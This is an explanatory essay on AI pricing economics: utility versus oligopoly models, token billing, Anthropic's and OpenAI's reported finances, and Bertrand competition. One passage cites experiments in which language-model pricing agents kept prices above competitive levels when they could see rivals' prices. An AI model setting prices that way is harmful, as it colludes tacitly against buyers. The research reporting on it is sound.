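# Will AI be sold as a regulated utility or a high-margin product? Competition, barriers to entry and regulatory capture

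## What would it mean to sell AI as a utility?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large models and sell access to them, both to people who chat with the models and to businesses that build software on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke on March 11, 2026, at an infrastructure conference in Washington run by the investment firm BlackRock, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. Altman said OpenAI foresees a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and customers "buy it from us on a meter". In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he also predicts that every model provider's business will come down to selling tokens, the small units of text by which these companies measure and bill use.

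Comparing AI to a utility combines ideas about billing, price and legal status. A household that buys electricity pays for the amount it uses, pays fairly little per unit, and usually buys from a company whose prices or service a public commission oversees. Each of these features can exist without the others. Cloud computing companies bill by the hour or the gigabyte, but they earn good profits and no commission regulates their rates. Salt is cheap, but no salt company is a public utility. American telephone companies were public utilities for most of the twentieth century, but many of their customers paid a flat monthly fee for local calls.

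### What a meter leaves open

Metered AI could be cheap or expensive, and Altman described both possibilities in the same talk. He hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry while admitting that it "didn't quite work" there. A few minutes later, he said that if OpenAI cannot build enough computing capacity, either it will have nothing to sell or the price will rise until mostly rich people can pay it.

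List prices per token already differ widely between AI models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compared what seven models cost per million tokens of output in mid-July 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the cheapest at $4.25, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the most expensive at $50, nearly twelve times as much. Metering doesn't necessarily lower customers' bills, either. When GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, switched from flat subscriptions to token billing, some users projected that their monthly cost would go from $29 to nearly $750, according to press reports that R&D World relayed. These were heavy users who had been getting a bargain under the flat fee, so their projections are little guide to the typical customer's bill. Altman conceded in June that token costs had become a "huge issue" for customers, as Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token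 user* (2026) reported. In Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*, he describes companies complaining that they had spent their whole 2026 budget in the first quarter. Unit prices can fall at the same time. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, put the drop in the effective price of a token at 41 percent between March and September.

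A low margin also doesn't guarantee a low price. A company that spends $9 to serve a customer and charges $10 has a low margin, but the customer still pays $10. At a conference in late April, Altman said he would be happy for OpenAI to be a "forever-low-margin" business so long as it could be huge and keep growing fast. In Stripe's transcript of the event, *A conversation with Sam Altman*, he also explains why he thinks large margins would be hard to keep: customers had just shown how easily they could switch from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's. Saying he would be happy with low margins does not commit OpenAI to them.

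The legal status of a utility is even further from what Altman described. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt, starts from Altman's remark and explains what the term means to lawyers. Public utility law developed around railroads, telegraphs, pipelines and banks, and at times covered grain elevators and slaughterhouses. It requires private companies to serve customers on fair terms, often at prices that a regulator approves. Businesses qualify more by resembling other utilities than by meeting a checklist, and Sitaraman does not include billing by the unit among the common features he lists.

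Altman gave no sign of wanting a regulator to set OpenAI's prices. He said that when society decides centrally how to ration scarce computing, the decisions "almost always go badly". He did say that the rules on how people may use AI should come out of the democratic process, but those are not rules about price. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* interpreted "utility" as a hint at public subsidy. It noted that OpenAI's finance chief had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for the company's data centers and that the company later retreated from the idea. That history is relevant, but Altman did not ask for a subsidy in the talk. On its face, his statement was about how AI would be billed and what he hoped it would cost.

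Even the billing is unsettled. By October Altman was saying that he disliked charging by the token. The page for a podcast interview with him, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), lists a segment titled "Token pricing is fake". A Chinese summary of the same interview, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (虎嗅网, 2026), reports that OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task for its next model and that customers objected strongly. They preferred paying by the token, even at the risk of paying for padded answers, to a price they could not check, so token billing has survived partly because buyers trust it.

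### How a request becomes a bill

An AI model costs money to train and then to run. In training, a very large number of specialized chips process a mass of data for weeks or months, and the result, Altman told the BlackRock audience, is "really just a file of numbers". The company pays for training before it has sold anything. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an adult then needs to solve a physics problem.

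When a user sends a question, the provider's software splits the text into tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. The model reads these and produces its answer one token at a time, with a new round of computation for each. Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens, and more for output. At the $25 per million output tokens that PitchBook lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a 1,000-token answer costs two and a half cents. An agent, which is a model that works through a long task by itself in many steps, might write 200,000 tokens while fixing a fault in a program, which would cost $5 for the output alone. If it fails and starts again, the customer also pays for the new attempt. This is why PitchBook argues that the price per token is almost no guide to the price of a task. A model at $6 per million tokens costs more to use than one at $25 if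 it needs five times as many tokens.

Many customers don't pay by the token. They pay a monthly subscription or use a free version, which in ChatGPT's case carries advertising. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* suggests that a usage bill would suit most people better than a subscription, but probably not those who have built AI heavily into their work. Rolfes, speaking in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, expects subscriptions to disappear as agents take on longer jobs, and calls Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Its computing costs, however, are contractual. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that the company has committed itself to years of computing, while its customers can leave at any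 time. An electric utility with a captive service area has much less of this problem.

The company that bills the customer is only one part of the supply chain. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell processors, which manufacturers such as TSMC make for them. Data center owners and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the processors and rent out computing time. Model developers rent that time, or build their own data centers, and sell tokens. Application companies buy tokens and sell finished products, such as a coding assistant or a tool for reading contracts. Several firms work in more than one of these layers. Google works in all of them, and OpenAI, which sells both models and applications, is designing a chip for inference only. A high margin in one layer is a high cost for the next, so a chip designer can make large profits even when the public pays little for tokens.

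With electricity, too, what companies metered was different from what customers wanted. Altman told a Stanford audience that early power companies advertised light at night rather than electricity, because few people knew what electricity was for, according to 李 in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. 李 also reports Altman's view that AI has yet to find its equivalent of electric light. Whoever finds it may work in the application layer, and may keep more of the money than the token suppliers.

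### Cost, margin and protection

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For AI, this is mostly the cost of computing for one more request, and it has been falling fast. Altman told the BlackRock audience that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper in the roughly 16 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its latest one at the time.

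Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so a company that takes in $100 and spends $40 on inference for its customers has a gross margin of 60 percent. The figure is easy to misread because it usually excludes the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per request to run, then over 100 billion requests training adds another cent per request, bringing the full cost to two cents. A seller who charges two cents reports a gross margin of 50 percent but makes no profit. If competition forces the price down to the one-cent marginal cost, the seller never recovers the $1 billion.

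Published accounts do not always include enough detail to calculate even the gross margin. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, which would suggest a margin of about 42 percent. But that spending covers more than serving customers' requests, as Sacra points out, so the gross margin is probably higher.

A moat is any lasting advantage that lets a company keep its customers or its high prices despite rivals. An assistant that has spent two years learning a law firm's files and habits gives its maker a moat, since a replacement would have to start over. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that newcomers face and that protects existing companies. The obvious one in AI is money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion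 to computing, and few newcomers could put up a tenth of either. Altman expects barriers of this kind to outlast any scientific secret. He said in March that the principles behind the models will end up fitting on a T-shirt, and that companies will differ "maybe most of all" in how much infrastructure they have. This is in tension with what he said in April about easy switching, because customers who can leave easily still have only three or four choices if only three or four companies own enough data centers.

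A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Water is the standard example, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would double the cost without delivering more water. Training AI models is partly similar, since two companies that each spend $1 billion on near-identical models have together spent $1 billion more than their customers needed. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, as when established hospitals persuade a state board to block a new one nearby.

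### Four ways it could turn out

We can use these terms to describe four outcomes, which differ in who sets the price, who may enter the market and who keeps the gains. "Margin" here means the revenue left after all costs, including training.

| Outcome | Who sets the price | Who may enter | Who keeps most of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive commodity | The market, close to cost | Anyone with the money and skill | Buyers |
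| Oligopoly product | A few sellers, well above cost | Anyone in law, few in practice | The sellers |
| Public utility | A regulator, at cost plus a capped return | Often only firms the regulator approves | Buyers, with a steady return for investors |
| Protected oligopoly | A few sellers, well above cost | Only firms that can satisfy the government's rules | The sellers already inside |

Altman's metered, low-margin company belongs in the first row, although people who hear "utility" may well picture the third. Different layers of the market could also end up in different rows, with expensive chips and cheap tokens, and so could older and newer models. In March, Altman said China had the cheapest inference for models two generations behind, while the United States led at the frontier. That is roughly what the market would look like if older models were a commodity and frontier models were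 an oligopoly product.

Critics of capture fear the protected oligopoly most because it is shielded from new competitors while remaining free to set its own prices. In a commodity market, competition keeps prices down. In an ordinary oligopoly, there is at least the threat of new competition, because high margins attract companies that can raise the capital to enter. A public utility may have no rivals, but in exchange for that protection it accepts a regulated price and a duty to serve. American hospitals come close to being a protected oligopoly in the many states that require official permission to open a new one, since most of those states don't regulate hospital prices.

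This outcome can also arise without anyone proposing it. Suppose a rule required every developer of a powerful model to spend $50 million a year on tests and audits. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it to comply, while a startup with $20 million would go out of business. The remaining companies would have fewer rivals and a good reason to defend the rule against attempts to relax it, even though it doesn't regulate prices and the people who wrote it may have thought only about safety.

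A rule can be costly without being a case of capture. Certifying an airliner is very expensive and surely keeps some manufacturers out, but few passengers would give up certification for cheaper tickets. Sitaraman notes a similar confusion about utility law, which some people call antimonopoly because it curbs abuses of power and others dismiss entirely as capture because businesses can benefit from it. The fact that a company profits from a rule is weak evidence of capture by itself. It matters more whether the rule addresses a real danger, whether a cheaper version would work as well, and whether anything limits what the protected companies can charge.

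## What do buyers pay for AI now, and what do sellers keep?

AI prices fell steeply between 2024 and 2026, but some customers' bills grew. This seems contradictory partly because people use "the price of AI" for several quantities. It can mean the price of a fixed capability, which is what a buyer pays today for answers as good as those of the best model two years ago. It can also mean the price of the newest model, whatever it can do, or the cost of a finished task, which depends on how many tokens the task takes and the price of each.

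Suppose a company uses AI to review supplier contracts. In 2024 a lawyer pastes a contract into the best model available and asks for a list of unusual clauses. By 2026 an agent does this job. It also reads earlier contracts with the same supplier, drafts changes and checks its own draft, so it uses fifty times as many tokens. The numbers below are invented.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 2024's best capability, per million tokens | $5 | $1 |
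| Price of the newest model, per million tokens | $5 | $5 |
| Tokens used per contract | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per contract, older capability | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| Cost per contract, newest model | 5 cents | $2.50 |

The price of the fixed capability has fallen by 80 percent, the price of the newest model has not changed, and the cost of reviewing a contract has risen at least tenfold. The company may still be better off. If the agent saves 15 minutes of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour, the company gets $50 of labor for at most $2.50 of tokens. But the 80 percent drop alone would be a misleading guide to the company's bill and the seller's revenue.

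### The price of a fixed capability

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, gives the broadest measure of the price of a fixed capability in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Its price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Prices fell sharply in every segment the OECD looked at, including coding and agents.

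The index adjusts for quality, as official price statistics do for computers. The OECD takes its data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The index compares each model's price per token in the cloud with a single quality score, which combines the model's results on common benchmarks. If a new model matches an old one's score at half the price, the quality-adjusted price has halved, even if the old model's price never changed.

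The index may overstate how fast prices are falling. If developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, measured quality rises faster than real usefulness and the index falls too fast. The index also measures price per token, so a model that needs three times as many tokens to reach the same score looks cheaper than it is. The OECD itself warns that agents can raise the number of tokens per task by orders of magnitude, so the effective cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure of 80 percent, but an error large enough to turn the fall into a rise seems very unlikely.

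The OECD also counts competitors. Each month it finds the cheapest model at each level of quality, and it calls the resulting line the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers with a model on that line rose from 2 to 8 in about three years, and they include large technology companies and younger American and Chinese firms. Over the 27 months of the price comparison, the number of developers making language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. A place on the frontier usually lasts only a few months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025), an academic paper the OECD cites, finds that this turnover affects established companies and specialized AI labs alike.

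The eight developers on the frontier are spread over the whole range of quality, because a developer can get there with a mediocre model if it is the cheapest of its quality. They are therefore not all competing to offer the best model. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Its numbers are consistent with many firms competing to supply last year's capability while only a few can supply this year's.

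### What companies pay in practice

List prices don't include discounts or show which models customers choose. Ramp, whose software American businesses use to manage their spending, measures the average price they actually pay per million tokens. This effective price fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, the 41 percent drop that Roytburg reported.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers trading down to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. If frontier models cost $2 per million tokens and the rest cost 50 cents, that shift would lower the average price by 9 percent without any seller changing its prices. Ramp's figure therefore isn't comparable with the OECD's, because a quality-adjusted index is meant to exclude savings from switching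 to weaker models.

Ramp's data also show a large price gap between the two leading sellers. From August 1 to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38 percent, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22 percent, to 90 cents. Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. Buyers of a true commodity would not pay double for one brand. Some of the gap may come from Anthropic's customers choosing larger models, but in that case they evidently think those models are worth the higher price.

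Even 90 cents is far below Anthropic's list prices. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists a million input tokens at $2 for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1. Output tokens cost five times as much. Much of the difference probably comes from caching. An agent sends the same files back to the model at each step, and Anthropic charges less for input that the model has already processed. It also discounts work that can wait. Multiplying an AI company's tokens by its list prices therefore gives a revenue estimate that is much too high.

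### The price cuts of 2026

Anthropic announced price cuts in August, and by early September OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80 percent. Both companies cut prices again on September 22, when they released new models. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cost top business customers 50 percent less than the previous versions. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 costs around 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before and promoted it on value for money, but the new OpenAI and Anthropic models removed much of its price advantage.

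The most expensive models have not become cheaper. In mid-July PitchBook listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at $50 per million output tokens, and in November Sacra listed Fable 5.1 at the same price. Customers who buy the most capable model pay as much per token as they did in the summer, though they get a better model.

Whether price cuts reduce a seller's revenue depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. To keep revenue constant, usage has to rise by about 70 percent if the price falls by 41 percent, double if it falls by 50 percent, and reach five times its original level if it falls by 80 percent.

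Evidence is mixed on whether total spending on AI keeps rising as prices fall. Mills cites a report by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that falling token prices were increasing usage and that total spending was rising. But in Ramp's data, the top 1 percent of spenders, who account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. That was a single summer month, and these firms still spent about $7,200 per employee per month. The drop makes the next few months of data worth watching, but it is not strong evidence that demand has run out.

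### What Anthropic earned

Outsiders relied mostly on leaks about Anthropic until October 26, 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. An amendment, *S-1/A-1*, added third-quarter results on November 2. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, so the 956 million shares it was selling would raise about $79 billion before fees.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amendment that third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. The largest expense, which Anthropic calls compute and infrastructure, was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone (Sacra). The table compares the first three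 quarters of 2026. Its first-quarter compute expense and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | $1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

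In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). It earned only 63 cents in revenue for each dollar of that spending, and its operating loss was $8.06 billion.

Anthropic's growth slowed and its margins narrowed in the third quarter. The company attributes its operating loss primarily to two items. One is a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. The other is $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute expense, for computing rented on short-term contracts at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. If the same capacity had cost 30 percent less, Anthropic would have kept another $1.5 billion, or 9 cents of every dollar of revenue. During a shortage, a good part of what customers pay for tokens goes to the companies that rent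 out computers.

Price cuts did less damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47. These figures probably understate the pressure on prices. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, so most of its effect will fall in the fourth quarter. Customers who move from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet also lower Anthropic's revenue per token without any price cut.

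Anthropic's widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is almost useless for judging the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, traces $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it might have to hand over became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money left the company.

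Cash gives a better picture. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic collected $3.93 billion from its operations and spent only $482 million on property and equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its capital spending is surprisingly low for the AI industry because it rents data centers that are, or will be, on other companies' balance sheets. At the end of June, it had signed leases totaling about $321.4 billion for capacity still to come, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

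### The margin with and without training

How profitable selling AI looks depends on which expenses are counted as costs of the product. Anthropic's compute expense includes both training and serving customers, so outsiders have to guess at its gross margin. If serving customers took 60 percent of the third quarter's compute expense, it cost $5.9 billion and the gross margin was 65 percent. If it took 80 percent, the margin was 53 percent.

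The next table starts from the 60 percent assumption and then adds further costs. Only the first row depends on the assumption.

| Costs subtracted from third-quarter revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| Compute for serving customers (assumed to be 60% of compute) | 65% |
| All compute and infrastructure, including training | 42% |
| All operating costs except stock-based pay and donations | 15% |
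| All operating costs except donation matching | 8% |
| All operating costs | −3% |

The same company in the same quarter can thus look like a lucrative software business, a moderately profitable manufacturer or a slight money-loser. The 15 percent is Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which excludes stock pay. That exclusion is generous, since employees would presumably want more cash if they got no stock. Excluding the donation charge is easier to defend because it has little to do with the cost of selling AI.

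The rows that include training are the better guide to what a frontier developer keeps, given the OECD's finding that a place on the frontier lasts only a few months. There is a case for treating training like a factory, which a company pays for once and uses for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used illustrative figures to argue that each generation of AI can pay for itself even while the company loses money on the next. But the sooner a model stops earning, the closer its training is to a running expense. A model that costs $3 billion to train costs $250 million a month if it sells well for a year, and $750 million a month if rivals overtake it after four months.

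They also bear on whether AI is already a commodity. Anthropic was selling well above marginal cost in the third quarter, whether or not there was a price war. Its revenue covered the computing for customers' requests and all its training and other research computing, with 42 percent left over. If competition had pushed its prices down to marginal cost, its revenue would have covered only the computing for customers' requests.

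### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion because they come from different versions of the prospectus and cover different sets of contracts. The $518 billion in Dina's article was in a draft that Reuters saw in September, and it covers six partners. After the October filing, Tully added up seven listed contracts and got $630 billion, while *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) quoted an investor who put the commitments at $637 billion. The October filing left the overall total blank. The November 2 amendment gave it as $895.4 billion, and a November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The last figure is the one to use for the total, though it covers purchase commitments and leases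 of all kinds, most of them for computing.

Anthropic could get out of some of these commitments. Its agreement with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Fried notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The firmest obligations are to the three big cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts them at a minimum of $276.2 billion, which Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. Tully's wider estimate is that 70 percent of his $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

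The payments stretch over almost two decades. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. The next year's payments therefore look manageable, but the later ones depend on sales that customers have not committed to. Signed contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue as of September 30. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected.

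Commitments on this scale make the margin fragile. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 20 percent lower with the same compute bill, the company would have had 27 percent of its revenue left after paying for compute, instead of 42 percent, and would have had a large operating loss.

### OpenAI, and the limits of one company's accounts

In 2025, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent about $34 billion, which left it with an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion. These are the latest comparable figures for the company, and they were made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, not in a filing. The *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

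That year, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in, and Anthropic spent $2.76. Anthropic then roughly broke even within two quarters as its revenue multiplied. OpenAI may not have done the same, because many of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users pay nothing, whereas 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use.

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay a large share of their income to suppliers that are also their investors. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At Anthropic, nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried points out that these companies charge for computing, take a platform fee, and also sell competing models. Thin margins for model developers therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that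 buyers get AI at cost.

Anthropic's accounts are also a poor guide to the industry's average margin because Anthropic charges more than its main rival. Compute took 58 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Ramp's customers pay Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens, so at that ratio about 52 cents goes to compute. A seller with the same costs and OpenAI's effective price of 48 cents would lose money on compute alone. This calculation is rough because it combines one platform's prices in September with a whole company's costs over three months. OpenAI's costs per token may also be much lower, since its customers may use smaller models, and Google's could be lower still because it runs its models on chips it designs itself. Without OpenAI's and Google's accounts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's margin comes from selling AI in general or from selling the version that customers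 currently prefer.

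## Why might competition push the price of AI down to its cost?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic kept 42 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for all its computing. Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that such margins can last. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that when companies sell the same product and compete on price, two are enough to eliminate all profit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because most people would expect two sellers to behave more like a monopoly than a crowded market.

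### Two sellers with the same cost

Suppose companies A and B sell equally good models, and each spends $5 to serve one unit, which is a million tokens. Customers want 1,000 units a day. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each company can serve the whole market by itself.

If both companies charge $10, each sells 500 units, makes $5 on each and earns $2,500 a day. If A cuts its price to $9.90, it sells all 1,000 units and earns $4,900. B now earns nothing, so it cuts its price to $9.80, which would earn it $4,800 and leave A with no customers. The cuts continue because the company with the higher price gains by undercutting the other.

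The two sellers stop cutting prices at $5, their marginal cost. Neither gains by moving from there, because it would lose money on every token if it charged less and lose all its customers if it charged more. No other pair of prices is stable. If both charge the same price above $5, either can gain by charging slightly less. If A charges $5 and B charges more, A can raise its price a little and still keep all the customers. Price therefore equals marginal cost, and adding a third seller would not change it.

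The result depends on five conditions. The table shows how the example changes when each one fails.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Identical products | If customers value A's model $2 more than B's, A can charge just under $7 while B charges $5. |
| Similar costs | If B's cost is $7, A can charge $6.99 and keep the whole market. |
| Free switching | If leaving A costs its customers $2 per unit, A can charge them just under $7. |
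| Spare capacity | If A can serve only 500 units, B can charge the other customers more, since they have nowhere else to go. |
| No collusion | If A expects a cut to start a price war, it gains $2,400 for a day and then loses $2,500 every day, so both stay at $10. |

### How well AI fits the conditions

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue that selling inference meets these conditions unusually well. They expect competition in a mature market to push the price of tokens toward marginal cost. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo (2026) are similarly pessimistic about model developers' profits, because they see developers as stuck between customers who can leave instantly and suppliers who each dominate their own layer.

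OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be selling identical products, since all three have stayed at the frontier and customers can see from hundreds of benchmarks that their models perform alike. *Ways to think about token pricing* argues that this is because the companies use mostly the same science and training data, and nobody has yet found a network effect that would give one of them a lasting lead. But Ramp's customers paid nearly twice as much for Anthropic's tokens as for OpenAI's throughout 2026. Either the benchmarks don't measure something that buyers care about, or many buyers don't shop around.

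There is some evidence that competing hosts of the same model don't converge on one price. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested hosts of six open-weight models. Prices for the small model Llama 3.1 8B differed by a factor of 8.8, and its accuracy on math problems ranged from 56 to 85 percent depending on the host. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price was almost unrelated to accuracy. On an easy classification task, all five hosts of the same model answered every question correctly, even though their prices differed by a factor of 8.8. Some customers may want the speed. Others have probably never compared hosts, and a host gains little by undercutting a rival whose customers don't notice.

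Narayanan and Kapur argue that knowledge spreads so fast that the leading companies spend similar amounts on training, and that their inference costs are even closer. Across the whole industry, however, costs vary more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 63-fold gap in training costs between providers, which it attributes to more economical model designs. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) estimates that a token costs about five times as much on three-year-old Nvidia H100 chips as on current ones. A company with costs that much higher can't force a rival to lower its price to cost.

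Switching is easy for a customer who only sends text to a model and gets text back. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call it a configuration change, and Narayanan and Kapur point to routing tools that work with any provider. Kshirsagar and Chen have in mind a customer for whom switching is harder, a company that has spent months connecting a model to its systems and has tuned its instructions and tests to that model's behavior. Even users of open-weight models show some inertia. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was still in regular use in late 2025, after newer Qwen models had come out. A team that has tested its software on one version has a reason to keep using it.

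Spare capacity is the condition that the AI industry most clearly failed to meet in 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July and soon had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve the demand (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8, a model of comparable ability, cost $25. Bertrand's logic implies a much lower price, but a company that is turning customers away has nothing to gain from a deeper cut. The shortage starts further up the supply chain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI processors' share of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process would rise from 9 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027.

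Narayanan and Kapur consider the shortage temporary, and their forecast is about a later stage of the industry, so high margins today don't refute it. They give no date for that stage, which makes the forecast hard to test until supply catches up. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38 to about 70 percent in a year, the opposite of what Bertrand competition predicts. While capacity is short, Cournot competition, in which sellers choose quantities, describes the market better.

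Narayanan and Kapur also think collusion is highly unlikely, because customers would leave for cheaper models just behind the frontier. That threat limits how high prices can go, but it doesn't bring them down to cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare $1.15 per million output tokens for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap wide enough to leave room for a comfortable margin. Companies can also keep prices high without an agreement if each sees the others' prices and expects them to retaliate against a price cut. AI companies publish their list prices, and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that three of them held almost 90 percent of the business market at the end of 2025. Letting software set prices might make such coordination easier. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026)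 describes experiments in which language models set prices in simulated markets and kept them above the competitive level when they could see price histories and rivals' prices. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices twice between August and late September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with tacit coordination between them.

### Who pays for training?

A price of $5 in the example covers the cost of serving customers and nothing else. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) sets out the condition under which a company will train a model at all:

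(price − serving cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. If a developer charges $6 per million tokens and serving them costs $5, it has to sell 1.5 quadrillion tokens to recover the training cost. At a price of $5.10 it has to sell 15 quadrillion, and at $5 it can't recover the training cost at any volume.

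A price war can still break out after companies have trained their models, because the training money is already spent. If a unit of use costs $5 to serve, a company with a finished model would rather sell it at $5.01 than not sell. But the company can anticipate the price war before it trains the model. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to train and would earn a company with no rival $6 billion after serving costs.

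| | B trains | B doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | Both lose $1.5bn | A gains $4.5bn, B gets nothing |
| **A doesn't train** | A gets nothing, B gains $4.5bn | Both get nothing |

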